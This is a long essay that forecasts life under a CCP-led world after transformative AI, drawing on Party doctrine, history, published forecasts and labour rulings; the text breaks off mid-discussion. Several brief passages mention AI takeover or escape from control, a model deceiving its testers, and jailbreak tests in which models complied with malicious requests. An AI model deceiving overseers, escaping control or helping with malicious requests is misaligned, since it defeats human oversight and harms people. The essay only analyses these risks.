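# What a world led by the Chinese Communist Party after transformative AI would look like

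## The question and how past conduct can answer it

The Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or the Party) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. Only China and the United States have laboratories that build AI near the limit of what is now possible, and many people in the field expect AI to take over most human work within years or decades. If the Party led the world after AI had made labour cheap and goods plentiful, how would it treat dissenters, minorities, foreigners, and anyone who wanted to argue about right and wrong?

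Nobody has seen a world led by the Party after transformative AI, so any account of it has to be argued from the Party's doctrine, its conduct over more than seventy-five years (for most of which China was far poorer than it would be in that world), and theories about states that grow rich without needing their people's work. There is good evidence of what the Party did and fairly good evidence of why.

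### Who would be leading

The Party has about 100 million members, and hardly any of them have a say in national policy. In practice, the people at the top settle the lists for the leading bodies before delegates to the Party congress vote. Under the Party's constitution, the congress, which has about 2,300 delegates and meets every five years, elects a Central Committee, which had 205 full members after the congress of October 2022. The Central Committee then elects a Politburo, which had 24 members in 2022, and from within it a Standing Committee of seven, headed by the general secretary.

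The Party stands above the state. A provincial governor ranks below the provincial Party secretary, and ministries, universities and large firms have Party committees. Party commissions for political and legal affairs supervise judges, police and prosecutors, so no court can rule against the leadership. The People's Liberation Army is the Party's army, and its soldiers swear to obey the Party. The general secretary normally also chairs the military commission and serves as state president, the least important of the three posts.

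After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to prevent another Mao. They limited the presidency to two terms, encouraged old leaders to retire, and made major decisions by bargaining among a few top leaders. Xi Jinping, general secretary since November 2012, has undone most of this. His anti-corruption campaign has punished several million officials, including rivals. He chairs the commissions that took over much policymaking from the ministries. The Party wrote his "Thought" into its constitution in 2017, and the legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. In 2022 he took a third term as general secretary with no apparent successor.

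"The Party" therefore means both an organisation with a long history and its current leader, Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies. A policy that rests on Xi's own preferences may end when he leaves power, so a policy that several successive leaders maintained is better evidence about the long run.

### Five terms

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work people do, and so changes economies and states at least as much as industrialisation did. In a hospital, for example, AI might read the scans, plan the treatment, order the drugs and steer the cleaning robots, with only a handful of people on the payroll. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US laboratory that makes the Claude models, uses the shorthand "country of geniuses in a data center".

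*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for expecting a century's worth of technical progress in under a decade once the total thinking done by AI systems rivals the total done by people. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the AI total is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. This hardly matters while the AI share is small, but combined growth jumps once the two shares are similar. Fields that wait on slow experiments, such as drug development, would gain less than mathematics or computer science.

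Post-scarcity means that machines supply ordinary material needs with almost no human labour. A family gets food, housing and medicine much as a household in a rich city now gets tap water. Some things stay scarce however many robots there are, such as land in central Shanghai and the post of general secretary.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. A state whose AI could disable every other country's missiles and communications in an afternoon would have one. The United States did not have one in 1946, even though it was the only country with the atomic bomb, because it could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or from getting its own bomb three years later.

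A regime or a set of values is locked in when it becomes close to impossible to change for a very long time. Martin Luther was able to challenge the medieval Catholic Church, which had looked permanent in western Europe, because he found printers who would publish him and princes who would protect him. A church would be locked in if it faced no free printers or independent princes and its guards never aged or wavered.

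Moral reflection is the open process by which a society criticises and revises its values. British campaigners spent twenty years arguing in public against the slave trade, which most of their countrymen had accepted, and got Parliament to ban it in 1807. Such arguments proceed at human speed, and rapid technological change could outpace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining that the last century's technology arrived on schedule but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Moral reflection could fall behind in this way under any government, even one that did nothing to suppress it.

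### What "CCP-led" could mean

People who speak of a world led by the CCP may have any of three quite different worlds in mind.

In the mildest scenario, China is the largest power among several, as Britain was in the mid-nineteenth century. The Party governs its own 1.4 billion citizens with more money and better machines than it has now, and puts pressure on its neighbours. Other countries keep their own laws and armies. Chinese dissidents can still flee abroad, and foreign newspapers can still print what the Party bans at home. The stakes are very high for people in China and on its borders, and much lower for people in, say, Brazil.

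Another possibility is that China supplies most of the world's AI and writes the rules for it. One of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 describes part of this outcome. In it, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running models that are slightly behind the American ones but cheap and good enough, which gives the Party's leaders influence over those markets. Beijing is funding something similar. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists an $8 billion national AI fund in 2025 and a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

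How much power this would bring depends on how the models are supplied. A company that hosts a model can watch its users, alter the answers and cut off the service. A company that releases a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes the model work) gives up most of that control, because anyone who downloads the file can run and retrain the model. Anthropic complains that users can strip the safeguards out of Chinese open-weight models, and the same methods should remove much of the censorship too. The hardware is not always Chinese either. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping these models spread. A government that disliked a supplier's terms could switch to another, though not without difficulty. Control over the models matters in this world because it affects what billions of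 people can find out and which questions they can ask a machine.

In the last of the three worlds, the Party holds a decisive strategic advantage and nobody anywhere can challenge it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, alongside takeover by the AI itself. This outcome affects everyone alive and perhaps everyone born later. Only the Party can correct its mistakes, and people have nowhere to flee, no foreign press, and no differently governed country to show them an alternative.

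Past conduct is a better guide to some of the three worlds than to others. The Party's treatment of its own citizens bears directly on a world where China is merely the largest power. Its dealings with foreigners and its censorship of chatbots matter more for a world where China is the supplier. A world where the Party is the sole authority requires by far the most extrapolation, because one has to start from both records and imagine how the Party would behave without any outside pressure.

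### The balance in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, and China is close behind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model of October 2026 matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. Chinese firms are strongest in open-weight models. In July, Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi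 K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a US-UK government test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

The state-run China Daily gives a more flattering figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a performance gap of about 3 per cent. A small percentage gap is compatible with a lag of many months. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, less than 6 per cent below the 154 scored by Google's new Gemini 3 Pro. But it also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April.

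A shortage of chips and money holds Chinese AI firms back. Anthropic, which competes with them and campaigns for tighter export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. In November 2026 the US government and American labs also acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and training on American models' outputs; Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead growing from three to six months to nine months. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained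 its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

None of this looks like a decisive advantage for Beijing, but it doesn't rule one out if AI progress speeds up as much as some expect. At ten times the ordinary pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress, giving whoever held it a far larger advantage than a seven-month lead has ever given before.

### Motives and limits

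The Party's past conduct can help predict its future conduct only if we know what caused it. So for each policy, we need to find out why the Party adopted it and what stopped the Party from taking it further.

The Party's motive for a policy may be fear of losing power, material need, or doctrine, and is often a mixture. From 1958, household registration (*hukou*) tied country people to their villages, largely because the state could not feed and house them all in the cities. But need was not the only motive, since the system outlasted grain rationing, which ended in the early 1990s. The Party has loosened it, but a migrant's child can still have trouble getting into a state school in Beijing, where the authorities want to keep the population down and residents want to protect their own access to school places. Abundance would remove the need for rationing, but household registration might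 well remain.

Material abundance would less easily remove the party's fear of losing power. Soon after taking office, Xi told officials that when the Soviet party fell, nobody had been man enough to resist. He was talking about courage and belief, which more consumer goods don't supply. It is even harder to say whether abundance would weaken the party's doctrine, because Marx expected abundance and based his final stage of history on it.

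The most obvious limit is cost. In many years, China's published budget for domestic security has exceeded its defence budget, but the expense would be minor for a very rich state with cheap machines.

Poor information is another limit. Officials whose careers depend on meeting targets tend to report that they have met them. Li Keqiang, later premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the official output figures were unreliable. AI could collect such data directly, but it could also draw confident conclusions from whatever data officials chose to give it, so this limit may weaken without disappearing.

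Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, which limited its reach, and that powerful AI may end this need. The argument is partly right, but the limit was never as firm as it suggests. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters. The Party jailed him, found other commanders, and cleared the streets with gunfire on the night of 3 June. Rulers also depend on people as workers and taxpayers, and AI would reduce that dependence more because it would do the work.

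Foreign pressure has sometimes influenced the Party's conduct. The Party released the dissident Wei Jingsheng from prison in November 1997, within weeks of a state visit to Washington by Jiang Zemin, then general secretary. The Party would have less reason to make such gestures if China needed no foreign markets or technology, and no reason to make them if it had no rivals.

### A record made under scarcity

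A forecast that only extends this record could be too pessimistic. Poor governments conscript labour, seize grain and ration movement partly because they lack other resources, and leaders' ignorance has made some disasters worse than anyone intended. The Party also cites poverty in its own defence. Its 1991 white paper on human rights put the right to subsistence ahead of all others, and it can point to the nearly 800 million people who have left extreme poverty in China since the late 1970s. By that reasoning, the Party would have no grounds for delaying other rights once everyone has enough.

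The same record could also make a forecast too optimistic. Since 1978 the Party has let people trade, change jobs, travel and study abroad. Its leaders may have come to think that people should have these freedoms, or they may have allowed them only because they needed entrepreneurs, engineers and foreign customers. Both explanations fit the last half-century almost equally well, and they imply different conduct only once the Party no longer needs those people.

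The most informative cases are those where the Party's needs and preferences conflicted. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, wiping out a large industry and many graduate jobs during an economic slowdown. It put control and social policy ahead of growth. But in 2003 the government had stopped requiring couples to get a letter from their employer before marrying, which gave up some control even though the economy gained almost nothing from the change.

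## Published forecasts of a CCP-led AI future

In April 2025 Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can do, and USG is the US government. It seemed to him that prominent Americans in AI assumed CCP AGI would be worse, and he wanted someone to argue for that view.

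Several people have published forecasts of a CCP-led AI future. Few of them are China specialists, and most are arguing about whether the United States should race to stay ahead, so they often compare Beijing with Washington instead of describing life under the Party. But their forecasts rest on claims about the Party, and readers can check many of those claims against its record.

### A comfortable world that stops improving

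The most hopeful forecast begins with the number of future people. If people (or conscious software) spread through space, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in the future. In a future led by the Party, most of them would probably be culturally Han Chinese, as more than 90% of China's citizens are now. This could be because the Party assimilated minorities by force or because they made up a small share of the settlers. Either way, the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans, though awful, would hardly change total welfare when added up over trillions of lives.

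Anyone who thinks people have rights regardless of total welfare will reject this sum from the start. But it has a problem even for someone who cares only about welfare. Besides the harm it does, the persecution suggests how the government would treat other groups that don't fit in, and a population of trillions would contain many of them.

The hopeful forecaster also expects freer speech. Governments that fear overthrow police speech because it can grow into organisation. If everybody knew that overthrow was impossible, because tiny drones could disable anyone who took up arms, the Party could forbid violent rebellion and let people grumble. But dictatorships have seldom relaxed just because they were secure, and free speech is worth much less to people who know that nothing they say can change anything.

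The traditional argument against central planning is that no planner can gather the knowledge spread among millions of buyers and sellers. Superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) might be able to, and would probably at least spot a blunder on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. But the economy it had to plan would also be far more complicated, so markets might keep their edge. Alternatively, copies of one AI might make all the local decisions, which would preserve much of a market's flexibility without its independence, and nobody would own a fortune that could fund an opposition newspaper.

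Put these together and the average person might live rather well. The same forecaster can still think that a CCP-led future would lose most of what the future could be worth, because of what would happen to moral progress. Over the last few centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously than their ancestors did. If our descendants have as much left to learn, the best future would look strange to everybody now alive, and people would find it only by arguing, trying things out and dropping what failed. A few leaders with an official doctrine are badly placed to run that process. Their subjects might live pleasantly for a million years by the moral ideas of the early twenty-first century, and never find out what they had missed. (This doesn't depend on there being moral truths to discover. Most people would still prefer values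 that had survived open argument to values that a committee had settled for them.)

People who argue this way often add the weaker claim that most moral innovation has come from the West. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture and has free elections and a free press. One commenter in the LessWrong thread cited the political scientist Christian Welzel, who analysed survey data from 87 countries. He found more support in Japan than in the United States or Britain for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression, and the gap between Asia and the West vanished once he allowed for education and access to information. Another commenter said that China had practically no concept of animal welfare. Others pointed to Buddhism and disputed whether 14 or 5 per cent of Chinese people are vegetarian. This suggests that the Party is more of an obstacle than Chinese culture,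 and that a richer and better educated China might want more freedom than the Party allowed.

The West also has some frightening moral ideas. Many religious believers there hold that some people deserve endless torment, although in a survey of about a thousand people, slightly more Chinese than American respondents favoured creating such a punishment. Liberal government also might not survive transformative AI. Small groups might take powerful computers beyond the reach of any law and do as they liked to anyone who lived there, or to any minds they ran. Someone could weigh all this and slightly favour a CCP-led future, even if their family has a bad history with the Party. But these worries only make the alternative look worse, and give no reason to think the Party's world would be better than the hopeful forecast describes.

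### Who would share the wealth

One of Tomás B.'s commenters thought ordinary people would probably fare better under the Party. The commenter wrote that American productivity growth had enriched the very rich for fifty years while working-class wages stagnated, and that AGI would continue this trend until most people were powerless and living on a basic income at best. The commenter believed the Party had its capitalists under control, and rated a fair distribution of resources at least a hundred times as important as American-style free speech.

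A long reply accepted part of this. Xi does seem to believe in equality, its author thought, and has campaigned against corruption and extreme poverty. But Xi also dislikes what he calls "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy. During slumps, his government has preferred funding strategic industries to giving households money. He tells the young to "eat bitterness" (put up with hardship), and the state has clamped down on video games and boy bands. Boy bands pose no obvious threat to the Party's hold on power, so the clampdown on them counts against the view that a secure Party would leave people alone.

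The reply's author admitted that worry about the budget might explain the hostility to welfare, in which case AI would remove the cause. But if Xi opposes welfare because he believes it encourages laziness, as he says, AI would not remove his reason for opposing it.

The same commenter expected America to change course faster than China because it holds elections every four years, and compared a possible American turn to socialism with China's turn to capitalism after Mao. The comparison is odd because the Party reversed itself on almost everything within a few years, although it did so after its leader had died. China has no regular way to force such a change on a living leader, and medicine that kept leaders alive much longer would make this problem worse.

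In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expects powerful AI to make growth easy but thinks that sharing the wealth and securing political freedom will be hard. If he is right, we can infer little from a prediction of abundance in either country about who would benefit.

### Rule that nobody could end

The gloomiest forecasts are the ones Tomás B. was questioning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Free World Must Prevail* in June 2024 as part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could bring complete military dominance, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which better sensors and guided weapons helped an American-led coalition destroy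 one of the world's largest armies in a hundred-hour ground war while losing only 292 troops.

At home, he writes, a dictator with superintelligence would have robot police that never disobeyed and AI systems that used near-perfect lie detection to check each citizen for disloyalty. Coups and popular revolts, which ended earlier dictatorships, would become impossible. The Party could then impose its version of the truth permanently.

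Amodei reaches a similar conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Like his company, he expects machines to replace human enforcers. A powerful AI reading everyone's messages could list the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so, and an AI companion used for years could gradually shape all of a person's opinions. Amodei puts the CCP first among the actors he worries about, and thinks this outcome may even be the default within China. He also doubts that a balance of power would help the people inside. As in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, several blocs could keep each other in check while each repressed its own population. If so, 1.4 billion people could live under permanent repression even if China were only the largest of several powers.

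In the LessWrong thread, people who thought an American victory would be safer mostly pointed to institutions. They argued that American voters, courts, newspapers and non-profit groups can obstruct someone who tries to seize power with an early AGI, and that China has much weaker checks of this kind. China's secrecy might also keep the world from hearing about near-disasters; one commenter cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Others replied that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence in a democracy could ignore the courts and voters. Amodei takes this danger seriously. He puts democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

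The reply is a good argument against the view that an American win would guarantee freedom, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that American institutions would have a better chance of stopping a takeover in the months before anyone had that much power.

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he bases his case on the need for a system that experiments and corrects its errors, not on American values being right. The argument is attractive, but it counts against any single winner. One commenter in the thread suspected that American dominance would be more thorough than Chinese dominance, since Americans tend to think their values are true for everybody, while a Chinese AI might be content to let foreigners live by ideas it considered inferior.

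Aschenbrenner admits that the Party might behave responsibly abroad. China has one acknowledged military base overseas, while the United States has several hundred, and China has rarely fought far from its borders. But a country's restraint while it lacks the means to expand is weak evidence of what it would do if it had them. The United States had a tiny army in 1895 and took the Philippines three years later.

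Amodei suggested to Patel that everyone in an authoritarian country might have a personal AI that defended them from surveillance, in a form the rulers couldn't ban without losing power. He added that people had once had similar hopes for the internet and social media, and had been wrong.

### The scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026. In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China does not develop models as good as those until 2029 or 2030, and its AI companies have few markets beyond a handful of autocracies. In the second, Washington leaves loopholes in the controls open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Chinese firms and the army adopt them faster, and the army's hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure.

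Anthropic's introduction warns that China might even overtake America, but the second scenario describes only near-parity. It is therefore a forecast of a dangerous rivalry, with only hints about a world that the Party leads. Anthropic also has a financial interest, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants Washington to hold back. Others can check its claims about Chinese policing, so this interest is no reason to dismiss them, but its picture of what happens if Washington ignores its advice deserves more suspicion.

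Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied later that month in ChinAI with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic had written that a military could field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding has studied how more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and says they took far longer. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers who had AI write all their code spent every Friday for a while cleaning it up. Ding also thinks China is worse than America at spreading technology it already has. Chinese businesses, for instance, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

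A reader objected that Ding hardly considers what happens if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Some evidence already supports this objection. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Slow diffusion may also protect people less from their own police than from a foreign army. An economy has to reorganise around a new technology firm by firm, whereas a security ministry with a large budget can buy a system and order its officers to use it.

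Ding also argues that Anthropic offers a false choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, as though each country built everything itself. But the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and earlier a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. He objects too to technological determinism, the belief that a technology brings a particular politics with it. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, and Ding thinks people who expect Chinese AI to spread dictatorship are making the same mistake in reverse. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style networks would make a government more repressive unless it already wanted to be.

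This seriously weakens forecasts in which China exports its system by selling cheap AI to Brazil or Kenya, but it does not help people in China, whose government already wants to use AI for repression.

### A Party afraid of its own machines

All of these forecasts assume that the AI does what its owners want. If the AI might not, the Party's preoccupation with control may be an advantage.

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Party's elite, explained why to Patel in May 2025. He said Party leaders are very afraid that someone, possibly inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power, so they want to be able to stop everything. He pointed to a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for technology, said China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses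 advanced AI, ready to shut it down. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person, because every big Chinese internet company does.

*Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) gives more recent evidence of the same fear. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of the threats he saw in AI. The first was hostile forces using it to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation, which he listed before cyberattacks and espionage. Gardels concludes that in China, aligning AI with human values means aligning it with the Party.

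One might conclude from this that a Chinese win wouldn't be much worse than an American one. If the most likely catastrophe is an AI that escapes human control, the world may be safer with a government that would hate to be replaced. Beijing has also shown that it will put other aims ahead of AI progress. It has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which is evidence of caution because the rulings reduce what a company can save by buying AI. It also turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington agreed to sell them, but that is weaker evidence because Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

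Shih himself expects the Party to invest heavily in AI, and says that Xi badly wants to beat the United States. Any check on AI development would also depend on people being willing to report dangers. An engineer in Hangzhou who noticed a model deceiving its testers would have to tell superiors who might not want to hear it, and would risk punishment for telling the public. Chinese companies have not shown much sign of greater care either. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. A Cisco test cited in the LessWrong thread found a much smaller gap, with DeepSeek's R1 failing every time and OpenAI's GPT-4o failing 86 per cent of the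 time. Such tests measure whether a model will help a criminal, however, and are weak evidence of whether it would escape its makers' control.

Shih's account is also hard to reconcile with the hope of looser limits on speech. When Patel asked what would make the Party shut an AI down, Shih's example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. He thinks the Party would want people to check a model's output even if it had trained the model to be safe. The same fear that might lead the Party to restrain a dangerous AI also leads it to censor, so forecasters who expect the restraint should expect the censorship too.

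### What the record can test

Many of the disagreements are about how the Party behaves, and Chinese history provides evidence about that. It can't show how fast AI will improve or whether anyone will be able to control it, and the evidence on those questions is much weaker.

The hope that the Party would allow freer speech depends on it repressing people mainly when it feels threatened. Xinjiang and Hong Kong are good tests of this, because we can compare the danger the Party faced there with how far it went, and see whether it eased off afterwards. The hope that AI would prevent another Great Leap Forward depends on the leaders of the first one having lacked information. If they had the information and punished the people who brought it, a smarter adviser might not have helped. The same question applies to the one-child policy and zero-COVID, which the Party pursued with far better data.

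Whether the Party would share the wealth depends partly on its doctrine, and on whether Xi objects to welfare because of its cost or because of its effect on people's character. The forecast of stunted moral progress would look too pessimistic if Chinese universities and religious groups had kept real freedom to debate how people should live. Beijing's treatment of critics who live abroad is an easy check on the suggestion that it would leave foreigners alone.

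## The Party's doctrine of abundance and the higher stage of communism

Unlike most governments, the CCP has an official theory of what should happen when there is enough for everyone. Karl Marx set it out in 1875 in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his notes on the draft programme of the German workers' party.

Marx expected a society that had just emerged from capitalism to own its factories and land in common but still pay people for their work. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked, less a deduction for schools, health care, administration and people unable to work. They could exchange these certificates for goods that had taken the same number of hours to make. Marx thought this arrangement defective because a strong man would earn more than a weak one, and a father of four would have to feed his family on the same certificate as a bachelor.

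Marx thought society could stop keeping such accounts and adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" only in what he called a higher phase. That phase required abundance, but he also expected that people would no longer be tied to one narrow task and would work because they wanted to. AI might produce the abundance while leaving people with nothing useful to do, which would not fit that expectation. Marx also thought the distribution of goods follows from the ownership of the means of production, so by his reasoning, who receives the goods that robots produce would depend on who owns the robots.

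### Several dozen generations

In 1958 the Party tried to reach communism within years, setting up people's communes whose canteens served free food. Mao's successors postponed it. At the Party congress of 1987 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, said that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. This theory let Marxists accept private firms, hired labour and large differences in income, because a poor country had to develop first. Since the theory rested on China's backwardness, one might expect it to lapse once China was no longer backward.

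The Party has already conceded part of that. It uses the term "principal contradiction" for the main problem its policies should solve. Until 2017, this was the contradiction between people's growing needs and backward production. At that year's congress, Xi changed the second half to "unbalanced and inadequate development", meaning that China could now make plenty of things, but some people and places got far more of them than others.

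The Party kept the primary stage, however. In the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China*, last revised in 2022, the Party still expects the stage to last more than a century, keeps distribution according to work as the main rule, and names communism as its ultimate goal. It has set target dates for a modernised China (2035 and the middle of the century) but none for communism.

In January 2013, two months after becoming general secretary, Xi complained to the new Central Committee that some people thought communism out of reach or even illusory, which he blamed on their lack of faith in Marx's theory of history. In the speech, published in English as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, he insisted on the goal but was in no hurry to reach it. He quoted Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, as saying that consolidating socialism would take many generations,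 "a dozen or even several dozens". Three dozen generations of twenty-five years each would take nine centuries. Xi added that only seventy-odd generations separate Confucius from today.

AI could shorten that a great deal, but the Party has set no test that would oblige it to acknowledge this. Its constitution requires only that socialist society be "fully developed and highly advanced", and the Party decides when that is so. China could become twenty times richer and officially remain in the primary stage. The Chinese theorists Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025) list the development of society in the primary stage as a problem for the age of intelligent machines to solve in *A New Form of Human Intelligent Civilisation*, so they evidently expect the stage to last into that age.

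### Prosperity without "welfarism"

The Party's current answer to inequality is common prosperity, Xi's programme for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. In an August 2021 speech, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, he promised to bring income differences within an "appropriate range" by mid-century through taxes, social insurance, better rural services and more giving by the rich. He ruled out "rigid egalitarianism" and said a happy life comes from hard work. He also wanted to discourage "lying flat", the habit among some young people of doing the minimum and opting out of competition.

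Xi said that even when the state had more money, it must not overdo social security and must avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Officials have also objected to the expense, and China Daily said in 2021 that large and continuous welfare spending raises the tax burden on firms and individuals. AI could generate the wealth to pay for welfare, but once machines did the work, anyone living on a public income would look idle.

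State spending is broadly consistent with that speech. In 2025 the lowest basic pension for a villager was 143 yuan a month, about $20, while retired urban employees received more than 3,000 yuan on average. Public social spending is roughly a tenth of GDP, about half the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China's lower income explains only part of the difference, since Brazil is poorer per head and spends a much larger share. Xi also promised to reform household registration, and many smaller cities have eased their rules. But about a quarter of a billion people in China's towns still lack the local registration that gives full access to schools and benefits.

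Some evidence points the other way. Since 2025 the government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, whether or not they work. It wants more births, and seems to mind cash handouts less when they serve a national purpose. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, abolished the agricultural tax in 2006 and introduced a new rural pension in 2009, so a later leader could expand welfare without breaking with the Party's traditions. In its proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan, the Party called for household consumption to make up a noticeably larger share of the economy, though it listed industry and technological self-reliance first among its tasks.

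A Party with almost unlimited goods would therefore probably make sure that nobody went hungry. Under Xi, it seems much less likely to pay an income to people who did nothing the state approved of, though a successor might be more willing to.

### Whether AI brings communism closer

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted that planning would play a growing part in the economy over the next thirty years, because big data would let people see the market's invisible hand. Zhang Weiying, a free-market economist at Peking University, argued against this that data record what people have already done, while entrepreneurs imagine products that nobody has asked for yet. Better sensors might answer the older objection that knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, but they don't answer Zhang's. His objection does depend on machines being unable to imagine new products, which looks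 less certain every year.

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, agreed with Ma for different reasons. In the Washington Post in 2018, he argued that AI in private hands would make a few owners of data and robots immensely rich while everybody else lost their jobs, but that under public control it might at last make a planned economy work. In *AI Has Arrived. Can Communism Be Far Off?* (2018), the economist Kou Zonglai invited readers to take his article as economics or as science fiction. He thought people could do what AI can't, retreat to markets too small to be worth using AI in, or come to work for the sake of working. Kou equated the last possibility with Marx's communism and said it would require an end to private ownership of production that involves the whole of society.

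More recent theorists mostly try to fit AI into Marx's account of history. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Realising the "Two Inevitables"* (Wang Ke, 2021) argues that AI does not refute Marx's claim that capitalism must fall and the working class must win. *The Development of Artificial Intelligence, Changes in the Mode of Production and the Realisation of Common Prosperity* (Chen Mingsheng, 2024) goes much further. It predicts that machines will replace human labour on a large scale and publicly owned firms will gain ground, until a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everybody) becomes necessary, justified and affordable.

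Yang Tianyu argues in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* that such a payment could work in China but not in America. An American government would have to raise taxes to fund it. Firms would respond by automating more jobs, which would put more people on the payment and push taxes up again. China could instead fund it from the profits of state-owned firms, which by law belong to the whole people.

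Yang also writes that basic income is likely to "cultivate idleness" in capitalist countries, but it is hard to see why it wouldn't have the same effect in China. He also relies on the Party's leadership to keep AI serving common prosperity instead of a few technical oligarchs. Public ownership gives people a share of the profits only if they can make the managers hand it over, and Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who appoint those managers. Still, both articles are evidence that scholars can propose a basic income within Party theory, despite what Xi said about welfarism.

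### Keeping people in jobs

Government policy is closer to Xi's speech than to Chen's article. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for AI Plus, a national effort to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The welfare part covers "intelligent teachers", medical diagnosis and care of the elderly as well as employment (Cowhig 2026). Zhu Hongwei's *"Human-AI Collaboration" and the Transformation of Labor Forms* quotes the plan's aim of an "intelligent society" in which people and machines collaborate. So the government hopes people will work alongside AI, and its plan does not describe a society that no longer needs workers.

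Chinese courts and arbitrators have made it more expensive to replace workers with AI. In the best-known case, a technology company in Hangzhou paid a Mr Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of AI models. When the models took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000. He refused, and it dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or a relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided that adopting AI was not such a change, that the company had not shown the contract had become impossible to perform, and that the pay cut made the alternative post unreasonable (*Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, 2026). It published the ruling in April 2026, just before International Workers' Day. In an earlier Beijing dispute involving a map data collector,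 which officials publicised in December 2025, the arbitrators reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to the employee.

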